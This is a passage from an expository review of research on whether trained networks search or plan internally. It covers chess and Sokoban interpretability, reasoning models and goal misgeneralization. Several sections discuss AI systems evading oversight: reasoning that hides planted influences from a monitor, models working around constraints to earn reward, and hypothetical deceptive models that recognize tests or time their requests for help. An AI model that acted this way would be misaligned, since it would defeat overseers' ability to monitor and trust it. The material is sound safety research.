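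The policy network always uses 15 layers, so it is hard to test whether more computation helps. In a tournament where each player took its moves from a different layer, layer 10 had a rating of 1,082 and the full network 2,268. Later layers clearly improve the choice of move, but they would also do so in a network that refined its answer with heuristics rather than search. Training adjusts only the final output to predict moves, so the earlier layers' ratings may understate what the network has computed by that point.

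### Plans in a box-pushing agent

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues designed a network for the game that learns from reward alone, without a built-in search or model of the game. It has three layers and runs them three times before each move, with a memory that carries over to the next move. Because the network can repeat the same computation, the argument that a fixed number of layers leaves little room for search applies less strongly to it than to Leela.

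Guez and colleagues found that the agent solves more levels when it gets extra time before its first move. This suggested planning, but the evidence was only behavioural. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside the network. They trained simple probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next enter it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Across the board, these readings usually form connected paths from boxes to targets.

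They then edited the agent's plans in levels with a long route and a short one, which the agent normally takes. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate, by layer | Success rate with random patterns, by layer |
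|---|---|---|
| The agent's own route | 90% to 99% | 28% to 34% |
| The route of a box | 56% to 81% | 4% to 32% |

These were specially designed levels, 200 of each kind, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tried similar edits on difficult levels from a standard collection. The edits changed the direction of a push as intended in 49.3% of cases. The figure was 82.5% when the researchers tried every alternative direction and counted a success if any worked without obviously trapping the box. The agent tended to resist pushes that would trap a box. If the researchers stopped editing partway through a bad plan, the agent usually found and followed a better one.

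The plan therefore strongly influences what the agent does. Six extra thinking steps before the first move raised the success rate by 4.7%, and the plans that the probe read became longer and more accurate. Performance fell slightly beyond 16 steps.

The agent also delays, sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Forcing it to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. The researchers also trained versions with a smaller penalty for waiting than for moving. As the waiting penalty shrank, the agents replaced much of their circling with waiting, and the total time they spent circling and waiting stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that training taught the agent to use extra computation.

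Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish having a plan from searching, which also requires comparing several full or partial plans by their predicted outcomes. In 2024 they could not find a stored value for each plan, and concluded with low confidence that the agent doesn't search. They also found no link between the extra time the agent needed on a level and the number of positions A* had to explore to solve it.

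*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, gives a much more detailed account. The team found that the network keeps its plans in grids of numbers, with each grid standing for a direction. A high number on a square in a "right" grid means that a box on that square will go right. Erasing the stored values in the 59 grids that hold paths lowered the success rate by 57.6%, while erasing those in the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%.

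The network builds a path in several steps:

1. It marks possible moves next to the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends these marks one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. When a path hits a wall, a negative number spreads back along it and erases the last part, so that another path can form.
4. When two directions compete for the same square, each weakens the other until the stronger one wins.

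In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but within two moves only one was. When the researchers removed the connections through which the two directions weaken each other, both routes stayed active. The agent therefore represents competing routes, which the 2024 work had not established.

Taufeeque and colleagues interpret the strength of a path as something like its value, because targets strengthen paths, obstacles weaken them, and the network keeps the strongest. This is reasonable, but the evaluation isn't really separate from the plan, since the same number indicates where the path goes and how good it is. The strength of a path also doesn't fall with its length, although the training reward subtracts 0.1 points for each step. The network usually keeps short routes because they are the first to connect a box to a target.

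The researchers confirmed this by starting the agent with two partly built routes, each two squares short of the target. One route was 7 squares long and the other 13, and the agent chose the longer one. So it usually prefers short routes because of how paths grow, not because it compares their lengths.

They conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and that this agent is one. That conclusion is fair if a contest between growing paths counts as search and the strength of a path counts as an objective. A strict reader of the 2019 definition could accept the contest as search and still ask where the network represents its objective. They also found the main parts of the mechanism in four other networks they trained separately.

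### Learning from examples and planning a rhyme

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in their input, without any change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues proposed in 2023 that transformers can do it by running gradient descent internally, with each layer carrying out roughly one step.

Suppose the input gives two examples, in which 1 goes with 2 and 2 goes with 4, and asks what goes with 3. A simple model predicts y = wx and has to learn w. Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent on half the squared error, with a step size of 0.1, gives:

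w = 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 1

The prediction for 3 is then 3. A simplified attention layer can reach the same answer without ever storing w. It multiplies each example's answer by the product of that example's input and the new input, then adds the results:

prediction = 0.1 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 3

Two more steps of gradient descent raise the prediction to 4.5 and then 5.25, closer to the correct answer of 6. Von Oswald and colleagues found that small transformers trained on problems like this learned to compute something very close to these steps.

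More layers allow more steps, so extra computation helps. But the network improves a single estimate rather than choosing between candidates, so this is a borderline case of search, like ordinary gradient descent. Its objective is to fit the examples in its input. Taufeeque and colleagues accept that this might be mesa-optimization of a regression error, but say it isn't agentic behaviour.

Critics doubt that the result carries over to real language models, which learn from ordinary text rather than streams of regression problems. Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi compared in-context learning with gradient descent in one such model and found that the two responded differently to the order of the examples. This is a good reason not to treat all in-context learning as gradient descent, though a language model might still use something similar for some tasks.

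Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) offers clearer evidence of candidates in a working language model. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations already represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible last words. It normally ended the line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that word, the line ended in "habit" instead, and when they inserted a different word, the model wrote a line that led up to it.

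The model had therefore chosen the last word of the line before starting it, and the choice affected the words leading up to it. The experiment doesn't show how the model chose. It might have scored the two words against each other, or "rabbit" might simply have had a stronger association with the carrot in the first line. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that explanations of this kind hold only for the prompt the researchers studied, whereas an analysis of a network's weights applies to every input.

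### Arithmetic by rules of thumb and trouble with graphs

Networks can also perform well on a task without learning the algorithm that people expect. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2025), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied how language models do arithmetic. They found many neurons that each follow a simple rule. For example, a neuron might respond when the answer lies in a certain range and make answers in that range more likely. For 47 + 38, one rule might favour answers in the eighties and another answers that end in 5, so 85 is the only answer that both favour.

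This result fits poorly with the compression argument. Column addition takes only a few lines to describe and works for numbers of any length, so a strong preference for short descriptions should favour it over a large collection of rules. The models learned the collection of rules instead, as Vendrov's account would predict. But adding two numbers doesn't require search, so the result is weaker evidence about tasks where comparing options is the obvious method.

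Abulhair Saparov and colleagues studied a task of that kind in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2025). They trained small transformers on practically unlimited examples to find a path between two points in a network of one-way links. With a suitable mix of examples, the transformers learned to search. For each point, the transformers computed the set of points reachable from it, and each layer combined these sets to cover longer distances. This resembles the parallel method that a network with few layers could use to solve a maze.

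On larger graphs, the transformers had much more trouble learning the task. Neither adding parameters nor letting them write out their steps solved this. Training can produce a transformer that carries out a real search procedure, but it does so less reliably as the problem grows, even when the task requires search. This supports the worry that gradient descent may have trouble reaching search in small steps.

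The arithmetic models had no general algorithm, whereas Leela has one but sometimes overrides it. Sandmann and colleagues place their work between the studies that found working algorithms and the arithmetic result. Their forgotten puzzles suggest that search and heuristics can coexist in one network and compete to determine its output.

### Where the researchers looked

The chess and Sokoban studies can't show how common search is, because the researchers looked where they expected to find it. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles, removed those that a weaker network could solve or that Leela got wrong, and kept 22,500 (2.5%). They wanted positions that were likely to need look-ahead, and they don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

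Their filter also favored puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. These make up 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set. The evidence for look-ahead was weaker in the puzzles without this feature.

The choice of networks matters even more. Leela is trained to predict which moves a tree search will prefer, so its training favors look-ahead unusually strongly. Taufeeque and colleagues say they chose the Sokoban agent because other researchers already agreed that it plans. Its layers have the same grid layout as the game, and its loops let it extend a path repeatedly. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a different design and in an agent that plays a simple version of Pac-Man, but they write that it is still an open question whether a generic agent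 can learn to plan in a generic environment.

Suppose only 20 of 1,000 trained networks plan. If researchers picked three that were good at puzzle games and improved with extra time, they might well find planning in all three. They could get the same result if 900 of the networks planned. The result would show that training can produce planners, but would hardly help to tell whether planners are rare or common. To estimate how common they are, the researchers would have to choose networks without regard to whether planning seemed likely, then run the same tests on each one.

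The contrary evidence has a similar limitation. Rules of thumb work well for arithmetic, and the graph experiments used small transformers trained only on graphs. Even when a task seems to call for planning, a network may not learn to plan. Edits to the maze-solving network showed that it tends to move toward cheese, but gave no sign that it compares paths.

The table gives the answers for each network, with "unknown" where the experiments don't settle the matter.

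| Network and task | Several candidates? | Separate evaluation? | Causes the action? | Better with more computation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela's policy network, chess puzzles | Yes, at least two lines in some positions | It has one, but doesn't choose moves by it in forgotten puzzles | Yes, though late layers can override it | Later layers play better; extra time unknown |
| Recurrent agent, Sokoban | Yes, rival paths | Partly, since a path's strength also serves as its score | Yes | Yes, up to a point |
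| Small transformers, regression from examples | No, one estimate that improves | Only the error on the examples | Yes | Yes, with more layers |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, rhyming couplet | Yes, two rhyming words | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |
| Language models, arithmetic | No, many rules that add up | No | Yes, the rules produce the answer | Unknown |
| Small transformers, paths in graphs | Yes, many reachable points | Only whether the goal can be reached | Yes | More parameters didn't solve large graphs |

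## Reasoning models that search in written text

Most of the experiments on trained networks looked for search within a single pass through the layers. A reasoning model can also search across many passes by writing text before it answers.

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model makes one pass through its layers to produce each token, and on the next pass it reads that token along with everything before it. If a model has 50 layers and writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, its computation can run through 500,000 layers in sequence, compared with 50 for a single token. Language models could write out their steps when asked even before developers began using reinforcement learning to train them to do it at length.

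Hubinger and colleagues predicted in 2019 that memory between steps would make learned optimization more likely, because it gives a network more time to compute. Their simplest example was a recurrent network, which carries activations from one step to the next. A reasoning model also gains computing time this way, by carrying forward the words it has written.

A reasoning model can also loop, because it applies the same weights at every token. It can therefore repeat a short search procedure without storing a separate copy for each repetition. This strengthens the compression argument and weakens the objection that search doesn't fit into a fixed number of layers.

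### Reasoning that lengthened during training

The Chinese company DeepSeek describes a clear example in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It took a model trained to predict text and gave it questions in mathematics, coding and logic, telling it to reason before answering. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the response followed the required format, not on the content or length of the reasoning. The company named the resulting model DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

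For each question, the model wrote 16 responses, and training compared them with each other:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Ignoring the format reward, suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If four of the 16 responses are correct, each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The advantage applies to the whole response, so if a correct response contains a false start and a correction, training makes those more likely too. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

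The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew steadily longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives. At one point it suddenly began to use "wait" much more often. In one response, partway through an equation with nested square roots, it wrote that it had reached an "aha moment" and started again from the original equation.

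Some of the lengthening occurred because DeepSeek raised the limit on response length. After 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps, it doubled the maximum to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. The rest of the lengthening is good evidence that rewarding answers alone can make a model use more computation before it answers.

### Trial and error in a number puzzle

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) asked why some models improve much more than others under this kind of training. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

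They trained two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, in the same way for 250 steps. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%. The researchers used another language model to count four behaviours in the responses:

- Verification: checking an intermediate result
- Backtracking: dropping an approach that isn't working
- Subgoal setting: breaking the problem into smaller steps
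- Backward chaining: working back from the target to the given numbers

Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before training, and its improvement coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking. To test whether the behaviours caused the improvement, the researchers first trained Llama on a small set of worked examples that contained them. Llama then did as well as Qwen or better. Examples with the right behaviours but wrong answers worked equally well. Examples replaced with meaningless filler of the same length left Llama at about 30% to 35%, so extra tokens alone did not help.

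This is strong evidence that trial and error in the text helps with Countdown. It also illustrates the worry about reachability. Llama had the same reward and the same opportunity to search, but it started without a tendency to backtrack, and training hardly produced one.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds the search

If the behaviours have to be present first, reinforcement learning may only bring out what the model could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts.

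The models trained by reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but the models they started from overtook them when both had many attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model was ahead by about 9 percentage points when each model had 128 attempts. The original could also solve nearly all the AIME problems that the trained model could. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the original model's responses to 25 very hard questions from another set and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24.

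They also found that the original model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's responses, and concluded that it could already produce that reasoning. This evidence is weaker because it comes from only two problems and the measure, perplexity, averages over every token. Suppose the original model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to each of five tokens in a 1,000-token response, where its usual choice would have 1 in 2. Perplexity rises by only about 3%, but the whole response becomes about 30 trillion times less likely.

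*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems a model had failed 256 times became solvable during training. The overall score didn't show this gain because a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. Part of the gain may be chance, since a model with a 0.1% chance of success fails 256 attempts in a row 77% of the time. But training only on the group of problems with the lowest success rate raised the score above the original model's on difficult benchmarks, which is harder to explain by chance.

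*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new abilities by improving steps that the model can already do. For example, a model that gets each step of a ten-step problem right 50% of the time solves the whole problem about 0.1% of the time. If its accuracy rises to 90% per step, it solves the problem about 35% of the time. One could call this improvement either sharpening or a new ability.

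Other results from 2026 are mixed. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compared a small Qwen model before and after training and found that its use of "wait" rose from 0.3 to 5.7 times per response. Shifting the original model's output further towards its already likely responses did not consistently reproduce the improvement on AIME problems. By contrast, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed what a model wrote but not how it internally represented errors in arithmetic. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) also found that a model's internal representations stayed largely the same. It reports that training on hard problems can extend what a model can solve, but that the model forgets how to solve easier ones.

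Reinforcement learning seems mostly to make a model's existing methods more frequent and reliable, and sometimes to combine them into solutions the original model would almost never have produced. If so, models learn much of their search by predicting human writing, which includes people's trial and error, and reinforcement learning then selects for it where it increases reward.

### Applying the definitions

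How a reasoning model counts depends on the definition and on whether the system includes the text.

| Definition | Does a model solving Countdown in text qualify? |
|---|---|
| Internal search with an explicit objective | Yes, if the text is part of the system; unknown for the weights alone |
| Selection, in Demski's sense | Yes, since it can discard failed attempts and only the final one counts |
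| Reaching a target from many starting points | To the extent that it recovers from mistakes, including any that someone inserts into its reasoning |
| Behaviour that a goal predicts | Yes, if it usually reaches the target |
| Adapting when the consequences of actions change | Yes, if it finds another solution when the prompt changes the rules |
| General-purpose search | Only if it also solves many other kinds of problem |

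A reasoning model trained on mathematics, coding and many other tasks comes close to general-purpose search as Wentworth defines it. It takes a goal from its prompt, proposes plans, rejects some and returns one. A user can retarget it without interpretability tools by writing a different goal.

Searching in written text doesn't show that a model has a mesa-objective. In Countdown, the user supplies the target, and if the user changes it from 32 to 33, a capable model will look for 33. A mesa-objective would have to be put in the weights by training and stay the same from prompt to prompt. It might be "do what the prompt asks" or "write what the grader will mark correct", which produce the same behaviour as long as the grader is accurate. The model might also have no such goal, only habits of working on whatever problem it reads.

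Tasks where the grading doesn't match the request provide some evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests called Impossible Coding Tasks, in which models sometimes got round a constraint to earn the reward, so the user's stated goal evidently didn't fully determine what they did. But the behaviour alone doesn't show whether a model did this because it aims to satisfy graders or because training rewarded similar workarounds.

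A network can also search in text without its weights implementing a search. Suppose it has learned three rules for Countdown: write down the next combination that isn't on the page, compare its result with the target, and stop if they match. No single forward pass compares alternatives, but the text the network produces is an exhaustive search. A model can also search internally without writing the search out, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku represented two possible rhymes before it wrote either.

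### How much of the computation the text reveals

Reasoning text is faithful if it accurately reflects what led to the answer. One reason to expect some faithfulness is that a standard transformer can't do a very long sequential computation without writing text. The result of one pass can reach the start of the next only through the chosen token, and a choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues developed their measure of opaque serial depth to make this argument precise.

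*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a version of opaque serial depth that developers can calculate before training. This measure would probably grow slowly as standard transformers get larger, but could grow a lot in designs that reason in activations instead of words. It is designed so that ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't change it. It therefore gives an upper bound on how much sequential reasoning a model could do without text, but can't show whether the text a trained model writes is accurate.

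The limit also allows short computations. Early in training, Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen model wrote checks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it wrote out one combination after another but no longer wrote down its evaluation of them.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported something similar on a larger scale. It said that GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable widely released model, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the tests, Astra did a task while a second model, the monitor, answered questions about what Astra had done. For example, the researchers might add a hint to a problem and ask the monitor whether the hint had influenced the answer.

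When the monitor could read only the reasoning, it generally did worse with Astra than with Sol. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to shorter reasoning that leaves out evidence or is nearly empty, and suggests that Astra needs to put less of its reasoning into words. The gap mostly closed when the two models wrote equally long reasoning, but it remained in two tests where a planted influence shifted Astra's answers and its reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent of that influence.

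The results are mixed. In the test that included a patient's opinion in health questions, Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion's influence more often than Sol's did. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and says its findings about evading monitors come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade them. Still, evidence was missing from the written reasoning in ordinary conditions, which is enough to show that short or empty reasoning doesn't mean little computation took place.

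A change of architecture could widen the gap. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which run the same layers several times before choosing a token, and that several safety experts feared other companies would take the technique further. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* argues that the hidden computation is bounded, because no hidden state builds up without limit over the whole response, and that OpenAI has probably restricted the number of loops. The machine-learning writer Raschka points out that looping doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning, and that a larger model can also do more computation between tokens.

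A model that runs through the same layers enough times could do internally some of the trial and error that it now writes down. Researchers would have to examine and edit its activations to find this search, as they did with the Sokoban agent, which also reuses its layers.

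## How trouble with definitions changed the claims

A reasoning model counts as a learned optimizer under some definitions but not others. Readers noticed the same problem with much simpler systems soon after *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimizer". The paper's definition left out some of the failures that worried them, so they revised the claim that training will often produce mesa-optimizers. Hubinger narrowed the claim, Demski broadened it, and experimenters replaced it with one about behaviour.

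### Competent failure without search

Matthew Barnett pointed out in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019) that people, the standard example of mesa-optimizers, don't clearly meet the 2019 definition. He thought a person usually considers at most three or four options before acting, so the choice depends mostly on the heuristics that suggest those options. He also doubted that anyone could extract a coherent objective from a human brain. Wei Dai replied that the 9/11 attackers must have searched through plans. Barnett agreed that terrorist organizations might deliberate this way, but said he meant ordinary behaviour, such as looking for food or talking to people.

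His other example was an agent in a maze of keys and chests. Training rewards it for opening chests, which requires keys, so heading for the nearest key is a good way to earn reward. A simple network can do this by following a wall until it sees a key. The network has learned to aim at the wrong thing, keys instead of chests, but it doesn't search through plans.

Barnett suggested worrying instead about "malign generalization", in which a system does something so bad after deployment that we would prefer it to fail completely. Dai asked for a realistic case that didn't involve mesa-optimization. In *Malign generalization without internal search* (2020), Barnett described a lunar lander that earns reward for touching down on landing pads. Two flags mark each pad, but in training every pad also happens to be red. The lander learns three rules:

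- If there is red ground to the left, fire the left thruster at 45% and the right at 50%.
- If there is red ground to the right, do the reverse.
- If there is red ground directly below, fire both at 35%.

If the real pads are blue and a nearby crater is red, the lander guides itself competently into the crater.

Barnett argued that much more capable agents could work the same way, using simple outer rules to select among complex subroutines, such as one that computes the fastest route to Paris. That subroutine might search, but the failure would come from the rules that determine when it runs.

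Hubinger replied that such an agent is still optimizing, with an objective that depends on the situation, and that interpretability tools could read a fixed set of rules fairly easily. He was more concerned about agents whose objectives and optimization keep changing each other, as seems to happen in people. He also thought, though he wasn't certain, that a system needs optimization to have capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk. Barnett answered that one can invent an objective for any system, even a calculator, without learning anything about how it works.

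The lander is a convincing example of a system that competently pursues the wrong target without searching. It is weaker evidence that such systems could do great harm, because Barnett's more capable version may get much of its ability from subroutines that search. Hubinger could therefore be right about the most dangerous systems even though the 2019 definition doesn't cover every case worth worrying about.

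In the discussion of Barnett's first essay, Shah separated three worries. A system might generalize badly in any way. It might generalize badly in a way that we can usefully describe as pursuing the wrong goal. Or it might contain an explicit search algorithm, world model and utility function. He thought most readers of the 2019 paper worried about the third and should worry about the second. One of the paper's co-authors agreed, and admitted that he usually meant the second by "mesa-optimizer", although the paper had defined the term more narrowly. Two people could therefore agree that mesa-optimizers would be common but mean different things by the term.

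### Hubinger's narrower terms

In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), Hubinger kept the narrow meaning of "mesa-optimizer" and gave the wider problem its own name. Slightly simplified, his main definitions are:

- **Inner alignment:** a mesa-optimizer is inner aligned if perfect pursuit of its mesa-objective would not be bad by the standard of the base objective.
- **Objective robustness:** any agent is objective robust if the same is true of its behavioural objective.
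- **Capability robustness:** an agent is capability robust if it still achieves its behavioural objective well in new conditions.

In Hubinger's scheme, Barnett's lander is capability robust, because it lands skilfully, but not objective robust. If it isn't a mesa-optimizer, inner alignment doesn't apply to it. Inner alignment implies objective robustness, but a system can be objective robust without being a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger classed deception as an inner alignment problem if it requires mesa-optimization, and otherwise as a failure of objective robustness.

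This let people discuss the wider danger without first agreeing on how common internal search is. But it relied on the behavioural objective, which in turn relied on perfect inverse reinforcement learning. One commenter said it was far from clear what "perfect" means here, and asked for mathematical notation and at least a very simple model.

The same commenter gave the example of a well-meaning AI researcher who is unwittingly building a dangerous system. Hubinger's scheme implies that an agent with good aims and robust capabilities won't do anything catastrophic, so the researcher must lack robust capabilities. The commenter couldn't say in what sense. *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* (2021) traces part of the difficulty to an assumption that the most important catastrophes will be intentional, meaning they come from a bad objective. An approach that starts from generalization depends less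 on this assumption.

### Demski's attempt at a formal problem

Demski thought people had misunderstood the 2019 arguments. Some took the analogy with evolution to mean that only systems trained to pursue goals could become mesa-optimizers, and concluded that a network trained only to predict text would be safe. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), he wrote that arguments like this analogy only illustrate the problem, which is that nobody knows how to rule out misaligned mesa-optimizers.

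His own argument makes few assumptions. A large enough space of programs contains some harmful mesa-optimizers. A powerful training process keeps only programs that score very well, and some harmful ones will score that well, so there is some chance that training produces one. The task is to show that this chance is zero or very small.

Doing this formally requires a definition, and Demski considered "internal search" too vague. He proposed choosing a substitute that covers everything dangerous, even if it also covers harmless systems. If researchers can rule out the larger class, they have ruled out the dangerous one. He listed several candidates:

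- Errors on new data. This connects the problem to existing theory but ignores what happens inside the system.
- Errors weighted by importance. A system that errs once in a million decisions will still make about ten errors in ten million, and a harmful system could save one for the worst possible moment.
- Substantial reasoning after deployment. Researchers might limit this by limiting the number of layers or the running time.
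- An explicit representation of goals.

He was unsure whether the last two cover every dangerous system. Limits on running time are also weak against a system that has to keep running for years, because it can spread a harmful calculation over that period and do only a little at each step.

Demski also criticized a method that Michael Cohen presented in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). In this method, several models predict what a person would do, and the system acts only if they agree; otherwise, it asks the person. If at least one model is always accurate and harmless, the others can't make the system do anything that this model doesn't predict.

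This may take many models. If one training run in ten produces a suitable model, 22 independent runs give a 90% chance of at least one. But repeated runs of the same training method are probably far from independent. A harmful model could also still control when the system asks for help by choosing when to disagree. Cohen replied that a model that disagrees with the person has only one chance before the system discards it, and he doubted that even a billion well-timed requests for help could cause human extinction. Demski was more worried about influence through the timing of requests.

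One commenter on the prospectus argued that worrying about mesa-optimizers only because nobody can rule them out is "privileging the hypothesis", or singling out one possibility without enough evidence for it. The commenter also thought formal methods might be premature, since they wouldn't help much in writing a constitution or predicting how a particular person will behave.

Demski accepted that he had oversold his case. He still thought the broadest positive argument, that mesa-optimizers are among the possible programs and would score well, was enough for concern. That is a good reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence of how common mesa-optimizers are, because the same argument applies to networks that only memorize the training answers, and ordinary training usually avoids those.

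Hubinger also disagreed about the burden of proof. He thought the inductive bias of whatever method developers use will probably favour harmful systems, so finding a training method for which the arguments for this fail would be significant progress. An unfinished critique, *How likely are malign priors over objectives*, says a related argument asserts this kind of bias more than it defends it.

By 2021, researchers disagreed about how broad the definitions should be. Wentworth argued that many of Demski's cases come from a poor choice of objective or training data, and that "inner alignment" should cover only failures in which something manipulates an imperfect search. Adam Shimi, another researcher, suggested defining mesa-optimizers more broadly, as learned goal-directed systems, whether or not they search.

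### Moving the coin

Experimenters avoided much of this dispute by studying what trained agents do. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021; conference version 2022) distinguished two ways an agent can fail in new conditions. It can lose its ability to act sensibly, or it can keep that ability but use it for the wrong goal. They called the second failure goal misgeneralization, a term Shah had suggested. An earlier version had called it "objective robustness failure".

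Their formal definition uses the comparison between agents and devices from Orseau and colleagues. An agent's goal misgeneralizes if it earns little reward in the new environment and, on average:

P(behaviour | agent) > P(behaviour | device)

This leaves open whether the agent searches. The researchers checked the definition in a small grid, where a policy that reliably went to the wrong square had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, while one that got stuck had a probability of about 0.07.

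Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end. Its behaviour improved greatly when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins.

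"Go right" and "go to the wall" both fit this behaviour, so Langosco and colleagues made a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. Its training also used a second component, the critic, which estimates how much reward the agent can expect. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall and did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was present. Two parts of the system had therefore learned different proxies for the coin from the same reward.

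Langosco and colleagues also built Barnett's environment of keys and chests. They trained an agent with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. In another test, an agent trained to find a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of the cases where the red line didn't block the way.

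These experiments are strong evidence that agents can competently pursue the wrong target after training with the right reward. But Langosco and colleagues say their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization. They add in a footnote that goal misgeneralization might be the same as misaligned mesa-optimization under a broad enough definition.

### What later work added

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun result and found that an agent learned to go to coins anywhere in a level if the training coins were spread over the rightmost 20%. *CoinRun* (2023) shows why the raw score can be misleading. An agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with a baseline of 55.50%, and the difference might just come from avoiding monsters and lava. A method called ACE raised the figure to 65.42%, still only about 10 points above the baseline.

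Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help. This consistently improved performance, but methods that used the agent's internal state to decide when to ask requested help only after the agent had made a mistake. Further tests suggested that the agent's internal state didn't represent the coin at all. If so, nobody could correct the agent by finding a stored goal of "right" and replacing it with "coin", because the agent would have no concept of a coin.

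A change in the training criterion may help. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training for the highest average reward with training for the lowest worst-case regret. Regret is how far an agent falls short of the best achievable result. Suppose the coin is in an unusual place in one level in 1,000. An agent that ignores it there lowers its average reward by at most 0.1%, but may lose the entire reward in that level. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization is possible when training approximately maximizes average reward, but not when it approximately minimizes worst-case regret. In grid-world experiments, current regret-based methods were more robust, though they didn't always find the policy that the theory describes.

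Goals and capabilities may not correspond to separate parts of an agent. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that propose targets and then estimate whether they can reach them. To judge a target, an agent must know its own abilities, and better judgement also makes it less likely to pursue a bad target. Improving one component can therefore reduce both goal and capability failures. Research on the general problem now also covers language models. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) start from the premise that developers do the later stages of training on selected tasks, which inevitably differ from the conditions of use.

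The main advantage of studying behaviour is that claims about it can be tested. An experimenter can move the coin, count the failures and change the training levels to see what reduces them. Researchers can agree on the result even if they disagree about whether the agent optimizes.

But the definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't predict when it will happen or which proxy an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that offer more frequent feedback, but they say the outcome depends mostly on inductive bias. That is also the main uncertainty in the arguments about search. The definition also requires the agent to do badly in the test, so a deceptive model that recognized the test and behaved well wouldn't meet the definition. To predict how such a model will behave later, researchers still have to understand how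 it works.

### What reached peer review

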